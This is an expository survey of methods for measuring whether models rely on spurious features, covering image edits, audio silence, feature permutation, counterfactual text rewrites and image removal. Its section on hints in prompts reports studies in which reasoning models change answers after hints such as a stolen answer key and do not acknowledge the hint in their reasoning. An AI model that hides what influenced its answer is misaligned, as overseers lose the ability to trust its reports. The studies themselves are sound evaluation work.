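Features such as lighting or facial expression do not occupy a region that the measurer could mask, but a generative model can change them while keeping the image realistic. *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (Chen, Weissl and Stocco, 2026) presents DETECT, a tool that does this with StyleGAN, an image generator with thousands of adjustable settings called channels. Many of these channels each control a single visible property.

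DETECT first generates an image, such as a face, and finds the channels that most affect the classifier's score. It then shifts one channel at a time in the direction that should lower the score. A channel counts as influential if the score changes by more than 40%. A vision-language model compares the image before and after the edit and judges whether the relevant attribute changed. If the task is to detect glasses, for example, an influential edit to the eyebrows counts as spurious.

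Chen and colleagues tested two classifiers that both detected glasses with more than 99% accuracy but differed in the share of their influential channels that concerned glasses. The share was 65% for a ResNet-50 that the team had fully retrained for the task, and 41% for SWAG ViT, a transformer in which the team had trained only the final layers. The spurious channels concerned features such as eyebrow height and clothing in ResNet-50, and lighting and face width in the transformer.

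The percentages are less precise than they look. The 41% is 39 relevant channels out of a total of 95, with the other 56 counted as spurious, but the researchers had selected only 60 channels. At least 35 therefore seem to have been counted as both, perhaps because the same channel changed different things in different faces. The edits can also overlap. An edit to the eyebrows may alter the shading around the glasses, and a classifier could reasonably respond to that. DETECT also searches for the edits that do the most damage, so it shows which attributes can sway the classifier, but not how much they matter in ordinary photographs.

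### Silence as a clue to synthetic speech

With sound, the measurer can add noise, insert silence or remove a band of frequencies. Rubio, Bello and colleagues (2026), in *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures*, used all three to study detectors of synthetic speech. A good detector should respond to traces that synthesis leaves in the voice. But synthetic and genuine recordings can differ in incidental ways, such as how much silence comes before the first word.

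To find candidate shortcuts, the researchers measured eleven properties of each recording in ASVspoof, a series of public test sets, and compared their distributions in genuine and synthetic speech. In the 2019 edition, properties of the silent parts separated the two kinds strongly. In the 2021 edition they did so less, and in the newest one hardly at all. The researchers then matched edits to three groups of properties:

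- Silence: add 4 seconds of silence or noise before or after the speech.
- Frequency: remove the band 0–2, 2–5 or 5–8 kHz, or lower the sampling rate to 8 kHz.
- Energy: add noise at three levels, or change the peak volume.

They scored each detector with a cost that combines missed fakes and false alarms, and reported the rise in cost divided by the original cost. These are the results for adding 4 seconds of silence before the synthetic recordings in the 2019 test, with the costs after the edit worked out from the published figures:

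| Detector's training | Cost before | Relative rise | Cost after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 2019 data | 0.004 | 63.73 | 0.26 |
| Standard, 2019 and newer data | 0.006 | 15.60 | 0.10 |
| With silence trimming, 2019 data | 0.203 | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| With silence trimming, 2019 and newer data | 0.261 | −0.22 | 0.20 |

Rubio and colleagues conclude that the first two detectors rely on silence and that trimming silence during training removes the reliance. The relative figures exaggerate the contrast with the third detector, because the first two started with almost no errors. In absolute terms, the cost rose by about 0.25 for the first detector, 0.09 for the second and 0.10 for the third, so the third was no more stable than the second.

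The conclusion also assumes that the edits leave the traces of synthesis intact. Adding silence does not change the recorded speech, but it may reduce how much of it reaches the detector, which takes in about 4.04 seconds of sound. If the researchers added the silence first and then kept the opening 4.04 seconds, less than 0.04 seconds of speech remained. They do not state the order, but two results count against lost speech as the explanation. Adding silence after the speech, which would leave the opening in place, also raised the first detector's cost more than fortyfold. And when both genuine and synthetic recordings began with silence, the third detector's cost fell slightly, which would be hard to achieve with so little speech.

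A second problem, which is harder to rule out, is that the added silence was much longer than the silences in the training data. The first two detectors may therefore have failed because the recordings were unfamiliar, as ResNet-50 did with black squares. The detectors trained with silence trimming were also trained on recordings with background noise, masked stretches and shifted timing, which may have prepared them for unfamiliar input in general. A better test would vary the silence only within the range found in the training recordings. The differences between genuine and synthetic recordings make reliance on silence plausible, but these edits probably do not measure it accurately.

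The premise clearly fails for the frequency edits. Removing everything below 2 kHz from both kinds of recording raised the cost for every detector, which Rubio and colleagues attribute to the loss of genuine evidence. They interpret a large rise as a sign of a shortcut in one case and of lost evidence in the other, and the scores alone are not enough to determine which interpretation is right.

### Which operator to use

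| Operator | When to use it | Sign that it has gone wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise in a mask | The feature consists of fine detail | Noise on unimportant regions does as much damage |
| Black or another single colour | The model trained on images masked in this way | Answers pile up in a few unrelated classes, or depend on the fill colour |
| Blur | The detail should go but the colours can stay | A person can still recognise what the region shows |
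| Dropping tokens | The model is a vision transformer and the region covers whole patches | Dropping random patches flips many answers |
| Background swap | The object is easy to separate from the scene | Pasting the object back onto its own background lowers accuracy |
| Filling in the object's place | The aim is to test the background alone | The filling contains a new object or shows the old outline |
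| Generative edit | The feature has no fixed location, as with lighting | The edit also changes the attribute that the model should detect |
| Added silence | Silence differs between the classes | The silence is longer than any in training, or pushes speech out of the model's input |
| Removing a frequency band | The suspected shortcut lies in a band without genuine evidence | Every model gets worse, including those trained to avoid the shortcut |

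## Shuffling columns in tabular data

Each column in a table supplies realistic replacement values, whereas an image has no natural replacement for a missing region. Shuffling a column perturbs it by giving each row the value from some other row. The column keeps its average and spread but no longer carries information about the row. However, the new value may not fit the rest of the row, and researchers disagree about whether it should.

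### Permutation importance and model reliance

Breiman's permutation importance is a difference:

permutation importance = loss after shuffling − loss before

Fisher and colleagues define model reliance as a ratio instead:

model reliance = loss after shuffling / loss before

Each shuffle gives a slightly different result. To remove this randomness, we can combine each row with the column's value from every other row and average the loss over all the combinations. For 1,000 rows, that takes 999,000 predictions. A faster version splits the data in half and swaps the column's values between the halves, which takes only 1,000 predictions.

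A model reliance of 2 means shuffling doubles the loss, 1 means the loss stays the same, and a value below 1 means shuffling reduces the loss. Suppose x is 1 or −1 with equal probability, the outcome is always −x, and the model predicts x. The squared error is always 4. After shuffling, the prediction is right half the time, so the average error falls to 2 and model reliance is 0.5. Yet the model's output depends entirely on x, so a value below 1 does not mean that reliance is low. Fisher and colleagues note that models with a reliance below 1 are usually poor. In this example, always predicting 0 would reduce the error to 1. But a value below 1 could easily arise in a test for spurious features if the test data come from a setting where the spurious correlation is reversed.

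The ratio and the difference can rank two models in opposite orders. If shuffling raises one model's loss from 0.10 to 0.20 and another's from 0.01 to 0.05, the ratios are 2 and 5, but the differences are 0.10 and 0.04. As with the detectors of synthetic speech, a low starting loss inflates the ratio. *Quantifying the Reliance of Black-Box Decision-Makers on Variables of Interest* (Vebman, 2023) applies the measure to people, such as Supreme Court justices who interrupt lawyers. It gives a formal argument for using the difference to compare justices.

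### Equally accurate models can rely on different columns

Suppose that two columns are exact copies with a variance of 1, and that the outcome equals either column plus noise, also with a variance of 1. Every model of the form

f = a × x₁ + (1 − a) × x₂

makes the same predictions on real data and has a squared error of 1. Shuffling x₁ raises the error to 1 + 2a². Model reliance on x₁ is therefore 1 if a is 0, 1.5 if a is 0.5, and 3 if a is 1. Anyone who tested only one of these models and concluded that x₁ matters, or does not matter, for predicting the outcome would be wrong about the task.

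Fisher and colleagues therefore study the Rashomon set, which is all the models in a chosen class whose loss is within a set margin of a reference model's. The name comes from the Kurosawa film in which four witnesses describe the same encounter differently. Model class reliance is the range from the lowest to the highest model reliance in the set. In the example, it runs from 1 to 3 if a can be anything from 0 to 1. When the top of the range is low, no good model in the class relies much on the column, so dropping it barely raises the loss. When the bottom is high, every good model has to rely on the column. For a spurious column, a bottom close to 1 is desirable because some model of about the same accuracy hardly uses the column.

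The range can also help with a model that outsiders can't inspect. Fisher and colleagues studied COMPAS, a proprietary system that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending. They looked at flexible models that predicted COMPAS scores relatively well and computed how much such models could rely on race and sex. They concluded that race, sex and possible proxies for them are probably not the main factors in the score. This conclusion assumes that at least one of those models relies on these features as much as COMPAS does, which is hard to check from outside.

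Computing the full range is difficult, and Fisher and colleagues leave it as an open problem for neural networks. *CASHomon Sets* (2026) collects near-optimal models from several model classes and plots each feature's permutation importance in each model. On one task the set contained only one model, which made no errors, so the plot showed no disagreement between models.

### Rows that could not exist

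*Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) raises the main objection to shuffling. If a table records both gender and pregnancy, shuffling the pregnancy column creates rows that describe pregnant men. The training data contains no such rows, so the model has to extrapolate, and the score partly reflects how it does so. Blacked-out images raise the same problem, but in a shuffled table each value is realistic and only the combination is not.

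To show the effect, Hooker and Mentch generated data from a function with ten inputs:

y = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ + 0x₆ + 0.5x₇ + 0.8x₈ + 1.2x₉ + 1.5x₁₀ + a little noise

Each input is drawn uniformly from between 0 and 1. Since the inputs have the same scale, the coefficients give the right order of importance, with x₁ to x₅ tied. The researchers trained random forests, small neural networks and linear models on 2,000 rows, then shuffled each column in turn and ranked the columns. They repeated the whole procedure 50 times.

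When all the inputs were independent, all three kinds of model ranked them correctly. When x₁ and x₂ had a correlation of 0.9, the forests and neural networks ranked both above x₃, x₄ and x₅, and often above x₉, which has a larger coefficient. The linear models still ranked the inputs correctly. In a variant of the experiment, the effect shrank as the training set grew, and disappeared if the correlation was weak.

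A simpler experiment explains the result for forests. The outcome depended only on x₁, but x₂ was strongly correlated with x₁, so all the training rows had similar values in both columns. Shuffling created rows with a high x₁ and a low x₂, in a corner of the input space that had no training data. A decision tree divides the inputs into boxes and predicts the average outcome of the training rows in each box. A box that covers an empty corner must also include some training rows, which may be ones where both values are high or ones where both are low. The forest's predictions in the empty corners therefore varied with x₂, even though the outcome did not depend on it. In a sense the score is accurate, since the forest's output does depend on x₂ there, but this dependence would almost never show up on real data.

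Vebman's definition explicitly assumes that every combination produced by shuffling can occur in the data. If two yes-or-no columns never have the same value, for example, there is no right prediction for a row where both are "no". *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (2026) also requires this assumption for ordinary shuffling, but not for versions that draw a value to fit the rest of the row.

The damage from impossible rows depends on the model. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, repeated the ten-input test. Their forests also overrated x₁ and x₂, but their neural networks gave scores close to those for independent inputs. On a dataset of 506 Boston housing records, the forest was much less affected than the other models, and the worst distortion came from a linear regression that included products of pairs of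 columns. Shuffling ZN, the share of land zoned for large plots, raised the regression's squared error by about 220, while always predicting the average price would give an error of only about 84. The regression predicted prices well on held-out data, so the problem appeared only when shuffling put unusual combinations into those products.

### Drawing a value that fits the row

The usual way to avoid unlikely combinations of values is conditional permutation, which replaces a value with one that is plausible given the other columns. Ordinary shuffling is called marginal permutation because it ignores the other columns. A simple conditional version sorts rows into groups with similar values in the correlated columns and shuffles only within each group. Zhu and Apley (2025) point out in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* that when many columns are correlated, each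 group must cover a wide range of values to contain enough rows, so shuffling within groups still produces some unlikely combinations.

Fisher and colleagues suggest predicting the column from the other columns and shuffling only the prediction errors. Borgonovo and colleagues found that this could still create values outside the range of the data, so they first convert the columns to a common scale. Their method has five steps:

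1. Replace each value with its z-score by rank: the value that holds the same rank in a standard normal distribution. The median becomes 0, and the 90th percentile becomes 1.28.
2. Use a flexible regression to predict the z-scores of the chosen column from those of the other columns.
3. Subtract each prediction from the actual z-score to get an error.
4. Shuffle the errors among the rows and add them back to the predictions.
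5. Convert the new z-scores back to the original units by rank.

A row whose x₁ is at the 90th percentile has a z-score of 1.28. If the other columns predict 1.10, its error is 0.18. Shuffling replaces that error with another row's, say −0.30. The new z-score is 0.80, so x₁ moves to the value at the 79th percentile. Even an extreme z-score would only produce the highest or lowest value already in the column.

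Borgonovo and colleagues prove that the new rows follow the same distribution as the real ones if the data fit a Gaussian copula, meaning that the columns follow a multivariate normal distribution after step 1. In that distribution, pairwise correlations describe all the dependence between columns. Real tables often don't fit a Gaussian copula exactly, especially if they contain yes-or-no columns.

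Their second method uses knockoffs, artificial columns that imitate the real ones. They are built without using the outcome, and swapping any set of columns with their knockoffs must leave the joint distribution unchanged. Statisticians developed knockoffs to select relevant columns while limiting the share of false discoveries. Borgonovo and colleagues create them on the normal scale, convert them back to the original scale, and use them as replacement values.

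In the Boston regression, the five-step method reduced ZN's importance score from about 220 to 0.72, while knockoffs reduced it to 54. In the ten-input test, both methods produced scores close to the researchers' ground truth for the linear model and the neural network, but the forest's scores varied more.

But this ground truth is itself conditional. When x₁ and x₂ are independent, the correct score for each is 0.1667, the same as for x₃. At a correlation of 0.9, it falls to 0.0332, below the 0.0438 for x₇, although x₁ still has twice the coefficient. The test therefore shows that the algorithms compute conditional importance accurately, at least for two of the three models, but not that conditional importance measures how much a model uses a column.

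### Whether conditional permutation measures reliance

In a linear model with two correlated columns of variance 1, the conditional importance that Zhu and Apley calculate for the first is

β² × (1 − ρ²)

where β is the column's coefficient and ρ is the correlation. At a correlation of 0.9 the score is 19% of what it would be without correlation, and at 0.99 it is 2%, though the formula inside the model has not changed. Zhu and Apley consider this underestimate as serious as the extrapolation problem.

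The extreme case is a model f = x₁ in a table where x₂ is an exact copy of x₁. Suppose both are 0 in half the rows and 1 in the other half, and that the outcome equals x₁. Because x₂ determines x₁ in every row, conditional permutation changes nothing, and both columns get a score of zero. The model makes perfect predictions but appears to use neither column. Marginal permutation of x₁ gives half the rows the wrong value, which raises the error rate from 0 to 50%, while shuffling x₂ has no effect. Marginal permutation therefore correctly identifies x₁ as the column the model uses, even though half of the rows it creates by shuffling x₁ are impossible.

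*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) uses the same model to criticise conditional Shapley values. A Shapley value is a feature's average contribution to one prediction over all the orders in which the features could become known. With no features known, the expected output is 0.5. If x₂ becomes known first and equals 1, the conditional version raises the expectation to 1, because x₁ must also be 1, and x₂ gets credit for 0.5. If x₂ comes second, it adds nothing. Its average is therefore 0.25, although the model never uses it. In the marginal version, knowing x₂ does not change the expectation.

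| Column | Marginal permutation: rise in error rate | Conditional permutation: rise in error rate | Marginal Shapley value when both are 1 | Conditional Shapley value when both are 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁, used | 50 points | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| x₂, unused | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Conditional permutation misses the column the model uses, and conditional Shapley values give credit to the unused column, because both methods let one column substitute for the other.

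Janzing and colleagues argue that the confusion comes from treating the model's inputs as if they were the real-world quantities they represent. Age and income may be correlated in the world, but the model calculates its output only from the numbers it receives, and anyone can change one of those numbers without changing the rest. An input's effect is the effect of changing it this way, so the other inputs should keep their usual distribution.

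A defender of the conditional method can reply that if the two columns always agree, the choice between them makes no difference, and it may be pointless to ask which one the model uses. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) gives the example f = ½x₁ + ½x₂, again with identical columns. The function depends on both columns, but neither adds information once the other is known, and no real data could distinguish the function from f = x₁.

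Conditional permutation tests a model only on combinations of features that its data already contain, but the concern with spurious features is that the columns may stop being correlated. A classifier trained on photographs where cows usually appear on grass may later be given a photograph of a cow on a beach, and conditional permutation doesn't test how it would respond. The method also gives the lowest scores to columns that are strongly correlated with others, as spurious columns usually are because they accompany the core features.

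### Explaining the model or explaining the data

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that each approach suits a different purpose, and test this with Shapley values. Their first example is a model that predicts whether borrowers will default on a loan. For each applicant, they ranked the features by each version of the Shapley values, then set the features to their averages one at a time, starting with the highest-ranked. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This test somewhat favours the marginal version, because it changes one input without changing the others, which a real applicant may not be able to do.

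In their second example, they wanted to learn about biology. They took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to pick one column from a correlated group and ignore the rest. The conditional ranking found more of the 40 genes because it also ranked highly some genes that the lasso had ignored. That is useful to a scientist choosing genes for further experiments, but not to someone checking what the lasso itself uses.

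Assigning importance to an unused column can help an audit. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict deaths within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, but not body mass index. Conditional Shapley values still assigned body mass index some importance because it is correlated with the columns the model did use. They could also show that a model has indirect access to a sensitive attribute its developers left out.

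| Question | Method | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Would this model's output change if this column changed and the others did not? | Marginal permutation | Some rows may be impossible |
| Does this model use information in the column that the other columns could not supply? | Conditional permutation | A heavily used column can score zero |
| Does the column help predict the outcome once the others are known, whatever the model? | Knockoffs, used to select columns | The answer is not about a particular model |
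| Could a model of similar accuracy manage without the column? | Model class reliance | The answer depends on the class of models |
| Could the model be using an excluded attribute indirectly? | Conditional Shapley values | Correlation alone can produce a positive score |

Measuring reliance requires the marginal method, so we have to deal with the impossible rows it creates. One check, used by Borgonovo and colleagues, compares the distribution of predictions before and after shuffling. In the Boston regression, shuffling ZN produced a long tail of extreme predictions, a clear sign that the model was extrapolating.

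Another option is to shuffle correlated columns together, so that each row receives all their values from the same other row. In the example with two identical columns, this keeps them identical and still raises the error rate by 50 points. The increase shows that the model uses at least one of the columns but not which one, so if one is core and the other spurious, this test cannot determine whether the model relies on the spurious one.

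Zhu and Apley's method keeps the columns separate while staying close to the data. They divide a column's range into narrow intervals, move each row's value only from one end of its interval to the other, and record the change in the prediction. They then add up these changes across the range and use the variance of the resulting curves as the score. For a linear model, this gives β² times the column's variance, whatever the correlation. Borgonovo and colleagues tried a related index on the ten-input test, and it gave x₁ and x₂ the same importance as x₃, x₄ and x₅ even at a correlation of 0.9. But small steps test the model only close to its data, and a spurious feature may do harm when its correlation with the core features breaks down completely.

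## Editing the inputs of language and vision-language models

Text has no feature columns to shuffle, so the simplest perturbations delete or insert words. Deleting "rude" from "good food, but the waiter was rude" leaves an unfinished sentence, and a classifier's output may change because of the broken grammar as well as the missing complaint. An insertion keeps all the original words, but it can only add information. To remove or reverse something already in a text, a person or a language model usually has to rewrite it, and the rewrite may change more than intended.

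### Sensitivity as an average causal effect

An average treatment effect is the average difference that a change makes to an outcome when everything else stays the same. Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2021), in *Causally Estimating the Sensitivity of Neural NLP Models to Spurious Features*, built a measure for text on this idea and called it CENT. They gave film reviews random labels, 0 or 1, so that nothing in a review could predict its label. They then planted a feature, such as digits in place of similar-looking letters, in some or all of the reviews labelled 1, and trained a model to predict the labels. Finally, they took test reviews labelled 1 and compared the model's accuracy with and without the feature:

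CENT = accuracy with the feature − accuracy without it

A model that has perfectly learned the feature labels every altered review 1 and every unaltered review 0. Its accuracy is 100% with the feature and 0% without it, which gives the maximum score of 1. All four models reached this maximum when every training review labelled 1 contained the feature, but they differed in how well they learned a rare feature. On average, digits substituted for letters were the easiest feature to learn, and altered spacing was the hardest.

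CENT trains a new model on the planted feature, so it measures how easily a type of model picks up a feature, not what an existing model uses. In a second experiment, which came closer to reliance sensitivity, Zhang and colleagues trained the models on the original reviews and recorded how far accuracy fell when they added each feature at test time. Features that were easier to learn tended to cause larger drops, with a rank correlation above 0.6. But replacing letters with digits also makes words harder to recognise, so some of the drop comes from lost content.

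### Counterfactual edits by people

People can change the meaning of a text while keeping it natural. For *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) started with 2,299 restaurant reviews and had crowdworkers rewrite them to change the opinion on one aspect (food, service, ambiance or noise) and leave the rest alone. In a simplified example, a review praises the lobster and the decor but complains of a rude waiter, and the edit makes the waiter friendly. The final dataset has 15,089 texts, including the originals. Five workers checked the opinions in each text, and five rated the whole text from one to five stars. For 99% of the edits, most of the checkers agreed that the target aspect had changed as planned.

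The effect of an edit on a model is its output for the new version minus its output for the old one. Since people rated both versions too, the dataset also shows how much the rating should change. These are the average changes in stars when an aspect goes from negative to positive, for people and for a BERT classifier trained to predict the ratings:

| Aspect | Human rating | BERT's rating |
|---|---|---|
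| Food | +1.84 | +1.90 |
| Service | +0.98 | +1.42 |
| Ambiance | +0.93 | +1.27 |
| Noise | +0.72 | +0.75 |

Abraham and colleagues consider the two columns well aligned, and the order of the aspects is the same in both, but BERT reacted about 45% more strongly to service than people did. All four aspects are core features of a restaurant rating, so comparing core with spurious features would not reveal that BERT relies too much on one of the core features.

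Human edits are expensive, so Abraham and colleagues also tested ways to estimate an edit's effect without making the edit. The simplest was to find a different real review with the opinions the edited version should have, and compare the model's output for that review with its output for the original. None of six more elaborate methods clearly beat it.

Even these careful edits were often large. In one of the two most common cases, workers changed about three-quarters of the text to alter one opinion. Such a large rewrite can easily change the length or tone of a review too.

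### Rewriting twice

Language models can write the edits more cheaply, as they do in UNMASK. For *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) paid about $60 to have GPT-4o rewrite some 25,000 film reviews twice each. A language model can change too little or too much. One reviewer called a film the worst but kindly gave it a 2 instead of a 1. Told to make the review positive, GPT-4o changed "worst" to "best" but left the score at 2, so the new review contradicts itself. More often, the model also corrects typos or alters the grammar, tone or length. If a classifier scores well-written text higher, a test of its sensitivity to sentiment will then also measure its response to better writing.

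Reber and colleagues studied reward models, which score a language model's responses and help developers train it to give the kind of answers that people prefer. Their method, RATE, rewrites each response twice. For a response that has the attribute of interest, such as positive sentiment, the steps are:

1. Ask a language model to remove the attribute and change nothing else.
2. Ask it to restore the attribute in the rewritten version, again changing nothing else.
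3. Score both rewrites with the reward model and subtract the first score from the second.
4. Average the differences over many responses.

If a response lacks the attribute, the first rewrite adds it and the second removes it. The difference is always the version with the attribute minus the version without it.

Here is an example with invented scores:

| Version | Attribute | Score |
|---|---|---|
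| Original | Present | 5.0 |
| First rewrite | Removed | 4.2 |
| Second rewrite | Restored | 4.5 |

Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives a naive effect of 5.0 − 4.2, or 0.8. Comparing the two rewrites gives a corrected effect of 4.5 − 4.2, or 0.3. The remaining 0.5 is the difference between the original and the second rewrite. Both have the attribute, so this difference must come from something else that the rewriter changed.

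Reber and colleagues tested the method on an attribute that should not matter, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to reviews that started with a vowel. One such review scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant but also fixed the typos, which raised the score to −5.6. A second rewrite started with a vowel again, had no typos and also scored −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives a naive effect of −2.0, while comparing the two rewrites gives a corrected effect of zero. Over the whole dataset, the naive effect grew as they added more typos, while the corrected effect stayed close to zero.

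The cancellation requires two assumptions. First, the rewriter's unintended changes must have the same distribution whether it adds or removes the attribute, and whether the rewrite is the first or the second. If restoring the attribute in the invented example also makes the response longer, and the reward model adds 0.2 points for the extra length, then only 0.1 of the corrected effect comes from the attribute. The same problem arises if the rewriter shortens the text a little each time. Second, the unintended changes must change the score by the same amount whether or not the attribute is present. If typos lower the score more in a positive review than in a negative one, the errors may not cancel.

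Reber and colleagues then applied RATE to several leading reward models. Comparing the average scores of responses with and without an attribute gave much larger effects for length, complexity and helpfulness than RATE did, and a smaller one for sentiment. They suggest that the well-known "length bias" of reward models may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons, because longer responses differ from shorter ones in other ways. One reward model, whose developers had tried to reduce its length bias, had improved less than the simple comparison suggested and may have started to penalise complexity.

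The first assumption is hard to meet for length, because a rewriter adds material to lengthen a response and drops material to shorten it. The result still has support from a test on a sentiment classifier, which should hardly react to length. RATE estimated an effect close to zero, even when Reber and colleagues selected reviews so that the long ones were mostly positive. RATE can't detect whether the rewriter changed the intended attribute, so someone has to read a sample of the rewrites. A later section covers another safeguard, comparing the effect with that of random edits.

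### Hints inserted in prompts

Inserting text is a good way to test whether a model follows a particular cue. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), a team at Anthropic tested models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The team asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to one option. When the hint changed a model's answer to that option, they checked whether the written reasoning acknowledged the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), which repeated the test on 12 open-weight models.

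Young used 498 questions, some from a broad set of academic subjects and some at graduate level in science. For each question, Young picked a wrong option at random and pointed to it in six ways:

- A Stanford professor believes it is the answer.
- The model chose it in an earlier conversation.
- A metadata tag lists it as the answer.
- The automatic grader expects it.
- Someone obtained it through unauthorised access to the answer key.
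- It always appears as option A, with no added text.

A hint counted as influential only if the model switched to the answer it suggested. The average influence rate ranged from 20.2% of answers (MiniMax-M2.5) to 44.6% (Qwen3.5-27B). Across all the models, the stolen answer key changed 3,232 of 5,976 answers, and the supposed earlier conversation changed 650. The influence rate measures reliance on a hint, but whether that reliance is a fault depends on the hint. Every hint in this test was wrong, so following one always gave a wrong answer, whereas in ordinary use a professor's opinion is reasonable evidence.

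The acknowledgement rate measures how often a person reading the reasoning could find out about the influence. It ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The share of answers that change without acknowledgement depends on both this rate and how often hints influence the model. Qwen3.5-27B acknowledged 68.3% of the influential hints, a much larger share than Seed-1.6-Flash, but hints influenced it twice as often, so in both models roughly 14% of all hinted answers changed without acknowledgement.

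These percentages depend heavily on the test. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8% of influential hints in Young's test, against 39% in Anthropic's. Young gives three possible reasons for the higher figure: more explicit hints, a possible update to the model, and a looser standard for what counts as acknowledgement. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found 59% for DeepSeek-R1, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training.

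The standard for deciding whether a response acknowledges a hint can greatly change the measured rate. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young applied three classifiers to the same responses and got overall rates of 69.7%, 74.4% and 82.6%. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first with one classifier and seventh with another. For the professor hint, a method that first searched for phrases such as "the professor believes" counted 97.3% of the influenced responses as acknowledging the hint, while a language model that judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint counted 53.9%. The results differ because a model can mention the professor and then justify the answer on other grounds.

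A reader who sees only the final answer is also less likely to see the hint mentioned. In a keyword count, about 87.5% of the influenced responses mentioned the hint in the reasoning, but only 28.6% did so in the final answer.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that reasoning isn't false just because it omits a hint, since a short text can't describe everything that happens inside the model. When they allowed more computation while answering, the share of cases in which the reasoning mentioned the hint rose to as much as 90% in some settings. They also found that a hint can affect the answer through the written reasoning even when the reasoning never mentions it. Their objection applies only to the acknowledgement rate, because a model whose answer changes due to a hint has relied on that hint regardless of what it wrote.

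### Comparing edits with explanations

In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) edited information already in the question, rather than adding hints, and compared the effect with the reasons the model gave. In one example, GPT-3.5 had to choose between a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job. It chose the woman in 74% of 100 trials. When the researchers swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else, it chose the older candidate, now a woman, 70% of the time. It cited age, skills and personality in its explanations, but never gender. Tests that swap the names on job applications work in a similar way.

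Matton and colleagues calculate two numbers for each concept in a question. The first is its causal effect, the average over the edits of

sum over answers of p′ × ln(p′ / p)

where p is the probability of an answer to the original question and p′ is its probability after the edit. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the edit leaves the probabilities unchanged. For gender in the nursing example, it is 0.70 × ln(0.70/0.26) + 0.30 × ln(0.30/0.74), or about 0.42. The second number is the share of explanations that present the concept as a reason, which is zero for gender. The faithfulness score is the correlation between the two numbers across the concepts in a question.

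A second language model finds the concepts and writes the edits. To save on samples, Matton and colleagues estimate the effects with a statistical model that assumes similar concepts have effects of similar size across questions. They tested three models on 30 questions about social stereotypes and 30 from medical licensing exams:

| Model | Stereotype questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
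| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 | 0.30 |

With so few questions, the uncertainty is too large to rank the models. GPT-4o's score on the stereotype questions, for example, could plausibly be between 0.24 and 0.86. The results for individual concepts are more informative. In one medical question, the patient's mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answers, 0.32, but Claude's explanations never mentioned it. They always mentioned her vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07.

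A spurious concept can have a large effect for reasons other than bias. One stereotype question describes a rich man checking an oven and a low-income man asking for help with measurements, and asks which is incompetent. GPT-4o almost always answered that it could not tell. When the researchers removed the information about wealth, it often chose the man who asked for help. Wealth had a large effect (0.64), but much of it seems to come from safety training that makes the model avoid judging people whose social status is mentioned. In its explanations, GPT-4o cited only the question's ambiguity, but the question was just as ambiguous without the information about wealth.

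The method can miss a concept's effect when another concept carries the same information, as with duplicate columns in a table. Matton and colleagues suggest editing several concepts together.

### Removing the image

A vision-language model takes an image and a text, which form two natural feature groups. When a question asks what a scan shows, the image is the core group, and clues in the question's wording or answer options are spurious. The obvious test is to keep the question and remove the image.

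Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, did this with two sets of multiple-choice questions from medical journals, NEJM and JAMA. Each question combines a short case description with one or more images. These are the percentages of correct answers for three of their six models:

| Model | NEJM, with image | NEJM, without | JAMA, with image | JAMA, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
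| GPT-5 | 80.9 | 67.6 | 86.6 | 82.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0 | 65.0 | 84.8 | 74.9 |
| GPT-4o | 66.9 | 37.3 | 69.9 | 68.9 |

GPT-4o lost 30 points on NEJM and only 1 on JAMA, so the drop depends on the questions as well as the model. High accuracy without the image shows that the text is enough to answer many of the questions, but the model may still use the image when it has one, because the image and the text may support the same answer. Accuracy can also stay the same when some answers change from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, so counting the changed answers is also useful.

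A large drop in accuracy can also mislead. Gu and colleagues selected 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed were impossible to answer without the image, and on which guessing would score 20%. GPT-5 scored 66.3% with the image and 37.7% without it. GPT-4o scored only 3.4% without the image because it often refused to answer, and refusals lower accuracy without showing how much the model would have used the image.

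GPT-5's result without images seems to come from the answer options. When Gu and colleagues replaced all four wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions, its accuracy without the image fell to 20%, the same as guessing. With the image, the same change raised accuracy to 90.9%.

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) repeated the image-removal test on Gemini 2.5 Pro and three newer models: GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Across six sets of questions about images or videos, the models kept an average of 70–80% of their accuracy when the images and videos were removed, and they often described the missing image in detail. This percentage is accuracy without the image divided by accuracy with it, and it does not correct for guessing. One of the six sets consists of yes-or-no questions, on which a model that scored 70% with images and guessed at random without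 them would keep 71% of its accuracy.

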